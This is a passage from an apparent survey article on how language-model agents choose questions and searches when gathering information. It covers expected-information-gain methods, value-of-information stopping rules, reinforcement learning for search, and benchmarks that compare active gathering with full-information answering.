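The method above judges each question by its immediate gain. This can fail, as with the four-fault machine in the theory section, where the best first test was useful mainly for choosing the second. An earlier paper, *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tries to avoid the problem by simulating the conversation. For each question it might ask, the model sorts the remaining candidates into those that would give a yes and those that would give a no. It then generates follow-up questions for each group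 and sorts again, up to three questions deep. The agent adds up the gains along each branch, averages these totals over the branches, and asks the question with the highest average.

Hu and colleagues tested this on Twenty Questions, simplified medical diagnosis and troubleshooting, with GPT-4 answering the agent's questions. Across five language models, the success rate averaged 38.1% higher in relative terms than with prompting. The gain depended heavily on whether the agent had a list of the possible answers. In troubleshooting, GPT-4's success rate rose from 43.7% to 67.3% when it had the full list of 153 faults, but only from 38.4% to 43.5% when it had to think of the faults itself. Most agents don't have a complete list of possible answers, so the second result is probably the better guide to open-ended work.

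Simulating several steps ahead may not be the main reason for the gains. Hu and colleagues report that planning a single step ahead was already effective, and they limited the simulation to three steps to save money. In ordinary guessing games, there is usually a question that splits the candidates well, so there is less need for a first question that only sets up the second.

The sorting step also assumes that each reply rules out a whole group of candidates. Hu and colleagues note that this can fail in medicine, since a patient without a fever could still have COVID-19. An agent that discards COVID-19 at that point cannot restore it as a candidate by asking better questions.

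### Allowing for unclear replies

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, a paper from August 2025, deal with this by giving each candidate a probability of each reply. The score then has two parts: how uncertain the reply is now, minus how uncertain it would still be on average if the agent knew the answer. Their illustration is a game in which the agent has to identify a famous man born in the 20th century:

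- "Is this person European?": 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits
- "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?": 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits

The agent can hardly predict the reply to either question, so a method that looked only for an even split would rate the two about equally. But knowing who the person is would not help it predict the second reply, since few people know the musical tastes of Barack Obama or Steve Irwin at that level of detail.

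Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things, without telling the agent which ones. These are the success rates of GPT-4o after 20 questions, each with a standard error of at most five percentage points:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Written reasoning before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
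| Most even split of the candidates | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Full method, but the model picks the question by its own judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Full method, but without discarding inconsistent candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Across the six models, the full method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 points over prompting. The last two rows show where the gain comes from. The formula judged questions better than the model did, even when both had the same questions to choose from. The formula also depended on the quality of the candidates. For animals and things, scoring questions against candidates that contradicted earlier replies was worse than using no formula. This is a practical case of the wrong-model problem that Rainforth and colleagues warned about.

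Written reasoning helped GPT-4o here, but in Hu and colleagues' experiments it lowered GPT-4's success at guessing common objects from 50.5% to 20.7%. The models and prompts differed, and telling a model to "think first" does not reliably improve its questions.

A second test used films, which divide less neatly than animals. The agent had five multiple-choice questions to learn a simulated user's taste, then recommended ten films, which the same simulated user rated. The full method still did better than plain prompting, but by a smaller margin than in the guessing game.

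### Battleship: choosing, answering and acting

The Battleship experiment by Grand and colleagues separates several skills that the guessing games mix together. In their version, Collaborative Battleship, one player, the Captain, sees a partly uncovered board of 64 squares and can ask up to 15 questions and fire up to 40 shots. The other, the Spotter, sees the whole board but can only answer yes or no. Grand and colleagues recorded 126 games played by 42 people, then had language models play both roles on the same 18 boards.

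Their Captain allows for a Spotter who makes mistakes. If a fraction ε of replies are wrong, and the true reply is yes with probability p, then a question has the expected information gain

EIG = h(ε + (1 − 2ε) × p) − h(ε)

where h(x) is the uncertainty in bits of a yes-or-no event with probability x. Grand and colleagues set ε to 10%, so even a perfect halving question gains only 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A wrong reply also does less damage, because the Captain makes the boards that contradict it less likely without discarding them.

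When the Captain used this score to choose the best of up to ten proposed questions, information gain rose by up to 0.227 bits per question and reached as much as 94.2% of the maximum. The share of questions with zero information fell from 18.5% to 0.2% for Llama-4-Scout and from 14.6% to 1.2% for GPT-4o.

But better questions alone raised the two weaker models' scores by only 0.02 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on how many shots hit and how many ship squares the player finds. These models did not use what they had learned to choose good shots. Grand and colleagues then had a program choose the shots, which kept a large sample of possible boards, weighted them by the replies, and fired at the square most likely to contain a ship.

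A third component decides whether to ask or to fire. It compares the chance of a hit now with the expected chance after one more question, multiplied by 0.95 to slightly penalize waiting. If the best shot has a 30% chance now and would have a 40% chance after a question, the Captain asks, because 0.95 × 40% = 38%, which is more than 30%. If the question would raise the chance only to 31%, the Captain fires, because 0.95 × 31% is about 29%.

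With all three components, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782, while GPT-5 without them scored 0.716. Llama-4-Scout did better than the human players in 82% of comparisons on the same board, up from 8%. It also beat GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons, at about 1% of the cost. GPT-5 gained no significant advantage from the question and shooting components, and it may already do something similar in its own reasoning. GPT-5 is the most capable model in these experiments on choosing questions, and newer models may need such help even less.

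Grand and colleagues tested how reliably models reply as the Spotter by giving 15 of them 931 questions that human Captains had asked. People had answered 92.5% of these correctly, while GPT-4o-mini did little better than chance at 52.5%. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points on average when the models reasoned in writing and then wrote a short program to compute the reply from the board. GPT-4.1 improved from 75.2% to 90.9%, and Claude 4 Opus from 86.8% to 94.4%. Questions that depended on the earlier conversation remained difficult, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?", where the Spotter has to work out which ship "it" refers to.

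The same approach raised GPT-4o's success rate at Guess Who?, a game of identifying a face from its features, from 61.7% to 90.0%. Both games have rules simple enough that a programmer can write a generator of possible boards or characters. Grand and colleagues acknowledge that most real problems lack such simple rules, and suggest that an agent might learn the generator instead.

### Asking only when the reply is worth it

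The Captain in Battleship can ask up to 15 questions without penalty, but answering questions takes a person's time and patience. Dong and colleagues therefore built an agent that decides whether to ask a question by calculating Howard's value of information and subtracting a penalty for each question. The model estimates a probability for each possible answer, proposes a few closed questions, simulates the replies, and re-estimates the probabilities after each simulated reply. The agent asks the question with the highest value after the penalty, or stops and acts if no question's value exceeds its penalty.

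Suppose a mechanic is 80% sure that the battery is at fault and thinks the starter motor is the only other possibility. The owner's reply to one question would point to the right part 90% of the time, whichever is at fault. The mechanic would then be right 90% of the time by naming the part the reply points to, a gain of ten percentage points. Suppose also that asking carries a penalty of 0.2. If a right answer is worth 1, the expected gain from asking is 0.1, which is less than the penalty, so the mechanic should answer at once. If a right answer is worth 10, the expected gain is 1.0, so the mechanic should ask. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, so a confidence threshold would lead to the same decision in both.

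The first reply also affects whether a second question is worthwhile. If it points to the battery, the mechanic is 97% sure, and one more reply of the same quality could not change the answer. If it points to the starter, the mechanic is only 69% sure, and a second, independent question would raise the expected accuracy to 90%. That gain is worth about 2.1 when a right answer is worth 10.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks:

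- identifying one of 100 animals, where a right answer is worth 1
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, where a right answer is worth 10
- predicting which of three flights a traveller will choose, given five earlier choices
- buying a product from a simulated online shop after the experimenters removed details from the request

The alternatives were asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide, and stopping at a confidence threshold. The agent that asked nothing, which is the baseline for answering without gathering information, identified 1% of the animals and 6% of the diseases. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the value-of-information agent identified 76% of the animals after about 12 questions and 78% of the diseases after about 8. The difference mostly reflects how little the agent knew at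 the start.

The comparison with the other stopping rules is closer. For the animal and disease tasks together, Dong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and varied the price. The combined scores, after subtracting the price of all questions, were:

| Price per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (stop at 90% confidence) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (stop at 90% confidence) |
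| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (stop at 50% confidence) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The last column is a demanding standard because Dong and colleagues picked the best alternative for each price after seeing the results, whereas a designer would have to choose in advance. The rule still lost at the two highest prices. In the last row, the agent did worse than one that asks nothing. An agent that calculates correctly cannot do worse than that on average, which suggests that this one overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found the models' probabilities fairly accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

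The results with GPT-4.1 were also mixed. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, always asking the maximum number of questions scored slightly better than the rule on the animal and disease tasks, 14.40 against 14.14. In the flight task, the rule beat every alternative, 0.35 against 0.32, and used half as many questions as the best fixed number. In the shop task, it tied with a 90% threshold at the lower penalty, but at a penalty of 0.05, asking nothing would have scored slightly better.

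Two conversations show how the rule is meant to work. In the first, after eight questions about an animal, the agent was only 55% sure that it was an alpaca. The value of another question was no greater than the penalty for asking it, so the agent answered, correctly. In the second, after asking a patient nine questions, the agent was 90% sure of irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong. With a 90% confidence threshold, it would have stopped there. But another question had a value of 0.70 and a penalty of 0.05, so the agent continued, and after 13 questions it correctly diagnosed constipation.

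The rule requires someone to set the value of a right answer and the penalty for asking a question, though Dong and colleagues call it parameter-free because nobody has to tune a threshold. Its decisions are only as sensible as those two numbers. The penalty is also the same for the tenth question as for the first, although a user's patience may run out. The rule looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are valuable only together.

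### Training models to search

All the designs so far leave the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning instead updates the model as it attempts many tasks. Each trajectory receives a numerical reward, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. Engineers have to decide what to reward, and training optimizes the model only for that.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to search Wikipedia, with each query returning three passages. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training updates the model only on the words it generates, not on the retrieved passages, because it did not choose their content. Including the passages reduced average accuracy from 43.1% to 34.3%.

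The tests covered seven sets of factual questions, with a model of 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. These are the average shares of exactly correct answers:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No search, no extra training | 18.1% |
| No search, reinforcement learning | 27.6% |
| Model controls the search, no extra training (two designs) | 20.6% and 23.9% |
| One fixed search with the user's question, no extra training | 30.4% |
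| Model controls the search, reinforcement learning | 43.1% |

When this model controlled the search, it was less accurate before training than a pipeline that fetched documents once by a set rule, but far more accurate after training. However, the fixed-search pipeline had no reinforcement learning, so part of the gap of almost 13 points may come from training the model on questions of this kind rather than from its control of the search. *ReSearch* (2025), which appeared in the same month, also trains a model to search using only the final result as the training signal, without examples of good reasoning to imitate.

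A reward based only on the final answer does not penalize searches, and Jin and colleagues observed that the model searched more as training went on. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer that the retrieved passages support, and admitting ignorance gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. The reward also ignores safety, and a later section describes how search training affects refusals of harmful requests.

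Several methods from 2026 put a price on searching. *SAAS* (2026) first establishes whether the model needs to search for a given question. If it does not, the training subtracts a fixed penalty for every search. If it does, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer in any of the model's attempts. For N searches and a minimum of N_min, the two penalties are

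- search not needed: −α × N
- search needed: −α × max(0, N − N_min)

where α sets how strongly the training discourages searching. If two searches were enough and the model ran five, it loses 3α. The penalty applies only when the answer is fully correct. Without this condition, a model that expected to fail could limit its losses by not searching.

*AutoSearch* (2026) finds the minimum number of searches a question needs within a single trajectory. The model has to give a provisional answer after every search, and the minimum is the number of searches it has made when its answer is first correct. The reward then encourages the model to stop at that point.

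Both methods define "enough" by the first correct answer, which neglects checking. If the model guesses correctly after one weak source, training treats a second search for confirmation as waste. But the guess is known to be right only because training has a reference answer, which the agent lacks in use. A confirming search that looks redundant in training may catch an error later, as the third test did in the example of the four faults.

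*QREF* (October 2026) trains a component that rewrites an agent's search queries by rewarding the queries themselves. For each step, the training data lists the names and other items that the agent needs to find. The component earns reward when its queries find an item that the original queries missed, and loses reward when they miss one that the originals found. This gives a much more precise signal than a single score for the final answer, and it doesn't reward lucky guesses. But someone has to prepare the lists of needed items, and finding the evidence doesn't ensure that the agent will use it correctly.

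### Training models to ask people

Training a model to question people is harder because people cannot take part in many thousands of practice conversations. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to simulate the user instead. They started from 519 writing tasks that professionals in 25 fields had described, such as planning a mathematics course for young children. The agent received the goal and the basic facts. The simulated user also had the recommended procedure and the requirements for the finished text, and the agent could ask up to five questions to obtain them.

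Each question gets a reward of 1 if its reply draws on at least one hidden sentence, and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues chose this reward because scoring the finished text gives a weak, infrequent signal, especially early in training, when useful questions are rare.

After the questions, GPT-4o wrote the text, and another model checked what share of the requirements it met. The trained agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for the same model without the training and 0.51 for GPT-4o asking its own questions. Training the smaller model to imitate invented conversations lowered its score to 0.46. Compared with GPT-4o writing without any questions, the trained agent raised the score from 0.46 to 0.83 in social science, but only from 0.41 to 0.53 in technology.

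Three human judges also compared the trained agent's results with those of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in 30 pairs. They preferred the agent's questions in 62% of cases and o3-mini's in 20%. For the outlines based on the replies, they preferred the agent's in 50% of cases and o3-mini's in 22%. The judges did not have to answer the questions themselves, and their instructions were to favour questions that would inspire a brainstorming session.

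This reward doesn't account for the user's effort, so a question that takes ten minutes to answer earns the same as one that takes a second. As Huang and colleagues write the formula, a question also earns the reward again if it draws out a sentence the agent already has. Their published samples suggest that this leads to questions that are hard for users to answer. When planning the mathematics course, the trained agent asked the user how to "build on existing knowledge while using varied teaching methods", which is close to asking the user to do the planning. The simulated user can reply easily because its prompt contains the recommended procedure, but a teacher who came to the agent for a plan may have no answer.

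## Experiments that supply all the facts or make the model find them

A model that answers wrongly after asking questions may have asked badly, or it may have been unable to solve the problem even with every fact. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a full-information comparison, in which the same model also tries the problem with every fact in the prompt. The difference in accuracy is how much the model loses by having to gather the facts itself. Only a no-gathering comparison can show whether gathering was worthwhile. The experiments below cover everyday reasoning and question answering, and a later section covers medical versions.

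### Arithmetic with hidden premises

*GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A language model split each problem into a question and its premises, then wrote a separate document around each premise. One question is "How much more did Kelly pay than Becky in May 1990?" Its six documents include a price label and a discount record for each woman. The agent sees only the question, but it can search the document collection. Each search returns five documents, and the agent can page through further results.

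The full collection holds 32,315 documents for 7,323 problems. Where two problems shared a character's name, Zhu and colleagues gave them different dates so their documents would not conflict. They also removed the character's name from the text of 30% of the documents, so that an agent could not find everything by searching for "Kelly".

These are the results for some of the models on a sample of 100 problems:

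| Model | Right answers | Searches and page turns per problem | Runs that found every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7.4 | 42% |
| Grok-4 | 53% | 7.2 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 1.9 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 13% | 2.1 | 9% |

The two best models found every document in only about half of their runs. They still solved some of the problems where they missed a document, perhaps because they could infer the missing premise or did not need it.

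Zhu and colleagues estimate that having to search for documents lowers scores by about 33 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 80 for DeepSeek-V3. These estimates assume a score of about 100% when a model is given all the documents, because Zhu and colleagues kept only the problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had solved under that condition. This filter sensibly removes broken problems, but it favours the full-information side because it does not check whether an agent could find the documents by searching. For 12% of the sampled problems, no model found the answer by searching, and some of those may have been close to impossible to solve that way. The true drop is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the reported one.

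The accuracy a model loses when it has to find the facts itself also depends on the size of the document collection. When Zhu and colleagues cut the collection to a quarter of its size, o3's accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 25% to 54% with a sixteenth of the documents. A model's loss on one collection is therefore a poor predictor of its loss on another.

### Searching more and searching again

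The models that searched most did best, which suggests making the others search more. Zhu and colleagues tried this with three open models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Whenever one of them tried to stop, a prompt told it to continue:

| Model | Right answers, before and after | Found every document, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 37% → 40% | 24% → 44% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 20% → 13% | 17% → 32% |
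| Llama-4-Scout | 13% → 26% | 9% → 20% |

All three models found the complete set of documents about twice as often, but only Llama-4-Scout's accuracy rose to match. Kimi-K2 made nearly five times as many searches, but its accuracy rose only three points, and Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy fell. The extra searches retrieved the missing premises, so these two models must have had trouble using them or identifying which documents were reliable.

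Zhu and colleagues also looked at the order of the searches. They sorted the documents into 250 groups by meaning and matched each search to the nearest group. A search could open a new group, stay in the current one, or return to one the agent had left. Across models, the share of returns correlated strongly with accuracy, while the share of new groups correlated only weakly. About 25% of o3's searches were returns, compared with under 1% of GPT-4o's.

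In the problem about Kelly and Becky, o3 first searched the financial records with a query containing "ledger" and missed Becky's discount record, which it needed. It searched elsewhere, then returned to the financial records with simpler wording and found it. An agent that treated the first failed search as proof that the document did not exist would not have searched there again.

The correlation does not prove that returning causes success. An agent that makes only one or two searches has no chance to return, so the share of returns partly measures persistence. As a more direct test, Zhu and colleagues gave models a second search tool, identical to the first, and told them to use it to go back to earlier queries. Kimi-K2's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% with either the new tool or an instruction to think more. Qwen3-235B improved from 19% to 46% with the tool and to 31% with the instruction.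 Llama-4-Maverick dropped to 11% with the tool, and in most of those runs it failed to give its answer in the required format. Encouraging returns therefore helps some models, though part of the gain may come from planning more carefully.

### Models that do not ask

Zhu and colleagues left Claude Opus out of their main results, noting that Claude often asked the user for the missing information. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models ask the user when they need to. Its 210 questions each describe a little-known thing using only features it shares with a famous one. One question describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a fast projectile while the other side tries to intercept it in the air. The answer is hornussen, in which players strike a puck with a long rod and defenders block it with wooden boards, but the description also sounds like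 baseball.

A simulated user knows these distinguishing details but can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The agent has ten rounds, and in each it can search the web, ask the user a question, or answer. Deng and colleagues tested 17 models this way and also ran eight of them under three other conditions. These are the shares of right answers for five of the eight:

| Model | Answers at once | Can search | Can search and ask | Receives all the details |
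|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.6% | 9.5% | 13.7% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 5.2% | 8.8% | 10.0% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.1% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.9% | 7.3% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7.6% | 40.9% |

Deng and colleagues' summary contrasts 13.7% with 71.5%, but the first is GPT-5's score and the second is o3's. Having to gather the facts lowered GPT-5's score by 54 points and o3's by 61.

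The first column shows the scores when the model gathers no information. GPT-5 gained six points from searching and asking, about a tenth of what it would have gained from being given the details. The scores without asking are low partly because Deng and colleagues revised any question that at least two of three test models could answer by searching alone. Ordinary users' questions are less likely to suggest a well-known wrong answer, so the gap may be smaller in everyday use.

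Deng and colleagues attribute the failures to overconfidence, meaning that the models stopped because they wrongly thought they knew enough. The instructions warned the models that their initial understanding was "likely incomplete" and told them to gather evidence first. Even so, GPT-5 asked fewer than two questions on average when it had up to 20 rounds. In the main test, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 69 percentage points. The gap fell to 21 points when it was given all the details.

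The best evidence comes from requiring the models to ask questions. GPT-5's accuracy doubled from 20% to 40% when it had to ask at least eight questions before answering, so it evidently could ask useful questions but had not been doing so. Deng and colleagues also describe this as a rise from 14% to 40%, but GPT-5 scored 14% with a limit of five rounds, too few for eight questions. The 14% and 20% come from a sample of 50 test questions, so each one is worth two percentage points.

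Overconfidence is only part of the explanation. Forcing the models to ask questions helped Claude Sonnet 4 only modestly and made GPT-4o-mini worse. GPT-4o-mini already asked a question in 74% of its rounds in the main test but had an accuracy of 7%, so its problem was the quality of its questions or its use of the replies. o3 was much better calibrated than GPT-5 but asked less often. GPT-5's 40% is still far below the 68% it reached with the details supplied. No agent could close that gap completely, because eight one-word replies cannot convey everything in a description that typically runs to 60 words or more.

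### Working out what is missing

A model that decides to ask still has to work out which fact it lacks. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) isolates this step with problems that one more fact would make solvable. In the paper's simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to say how many are left. It already knows how many she ate, so from a list of possible questions it should choose the one about how many she had at first.

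On school mathematics, the best models chose the right question more than 90% of the time. The best score was 50% on logic puzzles and 47% on planning problems about stacking blocks. The right question could usually be identified in both of these harder tasks, since a standard search program that explored ten steps deep found it in 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 94% of the planning problems.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the models failed because they could not do the reasoning. They restored the missing fact, had each model solve the completed problems, and re-examined its choice of question on only the problems it could solve. The best planning score rose only from 47% to 54%, and the logic scores hardly changed. Li and colleagues conclude that being able to solve a complete problem may not be enough to identify what is missing from an incomplete one.

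The planning result supports this better than the logic result. The logic puzzles have true-or-false answers, and a model passed the check if it solved any one of the completed versions of a puzzle, so it could often have passed by guessing. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, passed on 1,101 of 1,150 puzzles but chose the right question for about one puzzle in a thousand.

The models also rarely noticed when a fact was missing. Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete planning problems and told the models to answer "not sure" when they lacked a fact. "Not sure" was the right answer in 42% of cases, but GPT-4o gave it in 0.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 4.6%. These models date from 2024, and later ones may do better.

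QuestBench supplies the list of questions, but an agent usually has to invent its own. AR-Bench tests this harder skill. It includes Zhou and colleagues' detective cases, puzzles in which the model uncovers a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions, and a game of guessing a four-digit number. After each guess, the model learns how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct but in the wrong place.

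GPT-4o identified the number within 25 rounds in 35% of games, although a good program never needs more than seven guesses. In 61% of the failures, it had misunderstood the feedback. It also often found a correct digit but not its position. In the detective cases, models tended to ask vague questions such as "Did you notice anything unusual?", and after 25 rounds GPT-4o had only about half of the key information. Undergraduates did far better than GPT-4o on the benchmark.

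Later rounds helped the models less than earlier ones. Their average progress towards a solution rose by 7.7 percentage points between rounds 5 and 10, but by only 2.5 between rounds 20 and 25. Raising the limit from 25 to 100 rounds improved Llama-3.1-70B's success rate at guessing numbers from 8% to 18% but barely helped with the other puzzles. A rule that makes the agent keep asking, like the fixed number of questions in the previous section, therefore cannot make up for poor questions.

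Zhu and colleagues point out that Zhou and colleagues, in their work on AR-Bench, compare active and passive reasoning on different tasks. The AR-Bench results therefore show that models do badly when they have to gather facts, but not how much better they would do on the same puzzles if given the facts.

### Facts that arrive in pieces

An agent that gathers facts also receives them one at a time, interspersed with its own text, which could lower its accuracy even if it chose every query perfectly. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured this effect separately by removing the need to choose queries.

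They split 600 instructions into pieces, covering tasks such as programming, database queries and school mathematics. In one example, a simulated user begins by asking how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages reveal that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. The user reveals at most one piece per message and picks whichever fits the conversation best. The model can therefore affect the order in which it gets the facts by asking questions, but it can get all of them without asking.

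Laban and Hayashi compared three ways of presenting the same instruction to 15 models:

- whole, in its original wording
- as a list of all the pieces in one message
- piece by piece, over several messages

The models scored 95.1% as well with the list as with the original wording, so rewording the instruction lowered scores only slightly. Their scores fell by 39% on average when the instruction arrived piecemeal, and even splitting it into just two messages lowered them.

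Piecemeal delivery mainly made the models less consistent. Laban and Hayashi repeated each conversation ten times. Scores at the 90th percentile fell by 16% under piecemeal delivery, while the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same model with the same facts could do well in one conversation and fail in the next. Setting the models to choose their words as predictably as possible did not solve the problem.

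Laban and Hayashi found that models often proposed a full solution before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that solution even after receiving new facts. They tested a reminder by adding a final message that restated every fact. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average score from 59% to 77%, compared with 91% when the same list opened the conversation. Since the final message contained every fact, the remaining 14-point gap must come from what was said earlier. Repeating all the facts given so far in every message helped less, raising the score to 65%.

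The mathematics problems in this study also came from GSM8K, so the results can be roughly compared with those from GSM-Agent. GPT-4o solved 94% of the problems when it received them whole and 68% when it received them in pieces, but only 23% of the GSM-Agent problems, where it had to search. Most of its loss in GSM-Agent therefore seems to come from having to find the facts. o3 solved 82% of the problems whole, 63% in pieces and 68% in GSM-Agent, so having to search may have lowered its score little more than receiving the problems in pieces did. The two studies used different problems and prompts, so these differences are only indicative.

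*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a further problem for systems that look up documents during a conversation. Splitting a question into pieces changes which documents the search finds, even when the meaning stays the same. Retrieval improved the answers overall, but every retrieval method tested still did worse with piecemeal questions than with whole ones. The size of the loss varied between methods that were about equally good with whole questions, so testing only whole questions would not have revealed these differences.

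### Results with newer models

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test with newer models and found that the average loss from piecemeal delivery was 33%, down from 39%. The loss shrank most in Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. The team advises users to have the model summarise all the requests so far and then start a new conversation from that summary.

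Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a similar comparison on five models in a paper from September 2026. The differences between whole and piecemeal delivery, in points on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Model | Loss from piecemeal delivery |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost less than the much older GPT-4o, but by less than a third. DeepSeek V3.2, also newer than GPT-4o, lost slightly more. These losses are absolute differences, so they can't be compared directly with the 33% and 39%, which are relative to the starting score.

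The same study tested how much of the loss comes from the model's own earlier replies. The experimenters took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, a small part of the total loss. The model's earlier mistakes are therefore not the main cause of the average loss, much of which remains when the facts are spread over several messages.

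In some conversations, though, a single reply did a lot of damage. The experimenters selected 237 conversations in which piecemeal delivery had clearly hurt the result and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but 64% of the conversations had at least one reply whose replacement improved the outcome. Some of these improvements could be luck, since trying several replacements gives several chances of success, but a check on some of Qwen3-14B's conversations found that the replacements still helped more than rerunning the conversation.

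GSM-Agent and InteractComp tested models that were current in 2025. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the gaps they found may have narrowed. Their scores are best used as evidence of how models fail when they have to gather facts.

### Measuring what a question recovers

Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, combined the no-gathering and full-information comparisons in one measure:

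recovery = 100 × (score after asking − score with the fact missing) / (score with all facts − score with the fact missing)

If a system scores 40 with a fact missing, 60 with all the facts and 48 after asking a question, then asking recovered 8 of the 20 lost points, or 40%. This figure is zero if the question doesn't help, and it can be negative if the reply is misleading.

Toles and colleagues took trivia questions that require combining several facts and deleted one of the facts. For example, the question might be when the composer of *Persian Surgery Dervishes* was born. The model can see that Terry Riley composed it but not when he was born, so it should ask for his date of birth. A second model replies with one fact from a list of about 40, and a third, small model then answers the trivia question.

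GPT-4o's questions recovered 42% of the loss caused by the missing fact, and those of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, recovered 27%. Questions written by one of the researchers recovered about twice as much as GPT-4o's.

These percentages probably overstate the models' skill. A dummy program that only repeated the trivia question recovered 22.5%, apparently because the second model tended to pick facts that shared words with whatever it received. Most of Llama's apparent skill may therefore come from how the test selects replies. Training Llama on those of its own questions that had drawn out the missing fact raised its recovery rate to 37%.

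The test required each model to ask exactly one question, with no penalty for asking. It therefore measures how useful the question was, but not how well the model decides whether to ask. GPT-5 lost many of its points in InteractComp on that decision.

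## Experiments that separate choosing observations from using them

An agent may answer wrongly because it looked in the wrong places or because it saw what it needed and misused it. Comparing active information gathering with answering from full information does not always show which mistake the agent made.

A same-observations comparison can tell the two mistakes apart. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking in Space*, express the idea as two subtractions. Let S(own) be a model's score when it explores for itself, S(random) its score with the views from a random walk, and S(ideal) its score with the views from the shortest route past everything it needs to see. Then

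- gain over random choices: S(own) − S(random)
- loss from imperfect choices: S(ideal) − S(own)

A model that reasons well but explores badly has a high S(ideal) and a low S(own), while a model that can't use what it sees scores badly no matter who chose the views.

### Exploring rooms

In *Theory of Space* (February 2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues placed models in simulated homes with three connected rooms and twelve objects. Each model knew what the objects were but not where they were. For up to 20 steps, it could turn, look at what was in front of it or go to an object in view, and it decided when to stop. It then answered questions about the layout, such as the direction from one object to another. One version of the task showed images of the rooms, and the other gave short descriptions, for example that a chair was near and to the front left.

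In the comparison condition, the model received a scripted explorer's record and only had to answer the questions. With images, the script turned around at each location so that every object came into view. The text descriptions gave only rough distances and directions, so for text a more elaborate script tracked each object's possible positions and chose the viewpoints that would narrow them down most.

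These are the shares of right answers, with the average number of steps the models took when they explored:

| Model | Images, script's record | Images, own exploration | Text, script's record | Text, own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 46.0% (17.2 steps) | 90.4% | 72.0% (11.4 steps) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5% | 57.3% (13.6 steps) | 86.5% | 81.5% (13.5 steps) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 43.1% | 29.6% (19.6 steps) | 73.6% | 65.9% (18.7 steps) |
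| Qwen3-VL | 24.9% | 21.3% (16.3 steps) | 45.6% | 36.8% (14.1 steps) |

Every model did better with the script's record than when it explored for itself. The gap for GPT-5.2 was 11 points with images and 18 with text, while for Gemini 3 Pro it was 3 with images and 5 with text. Qwen3-VL did poorly even with a complete record, so most of its difficulty was in using the observations.

Three people who explored for themselves scored 96.4% with images, in about ten steps, and 86.7% with text, in about eleven. The models, by contrast, did much worse with images than with text. The people worked through only five scenes of each type, so their scores are rough estimates.

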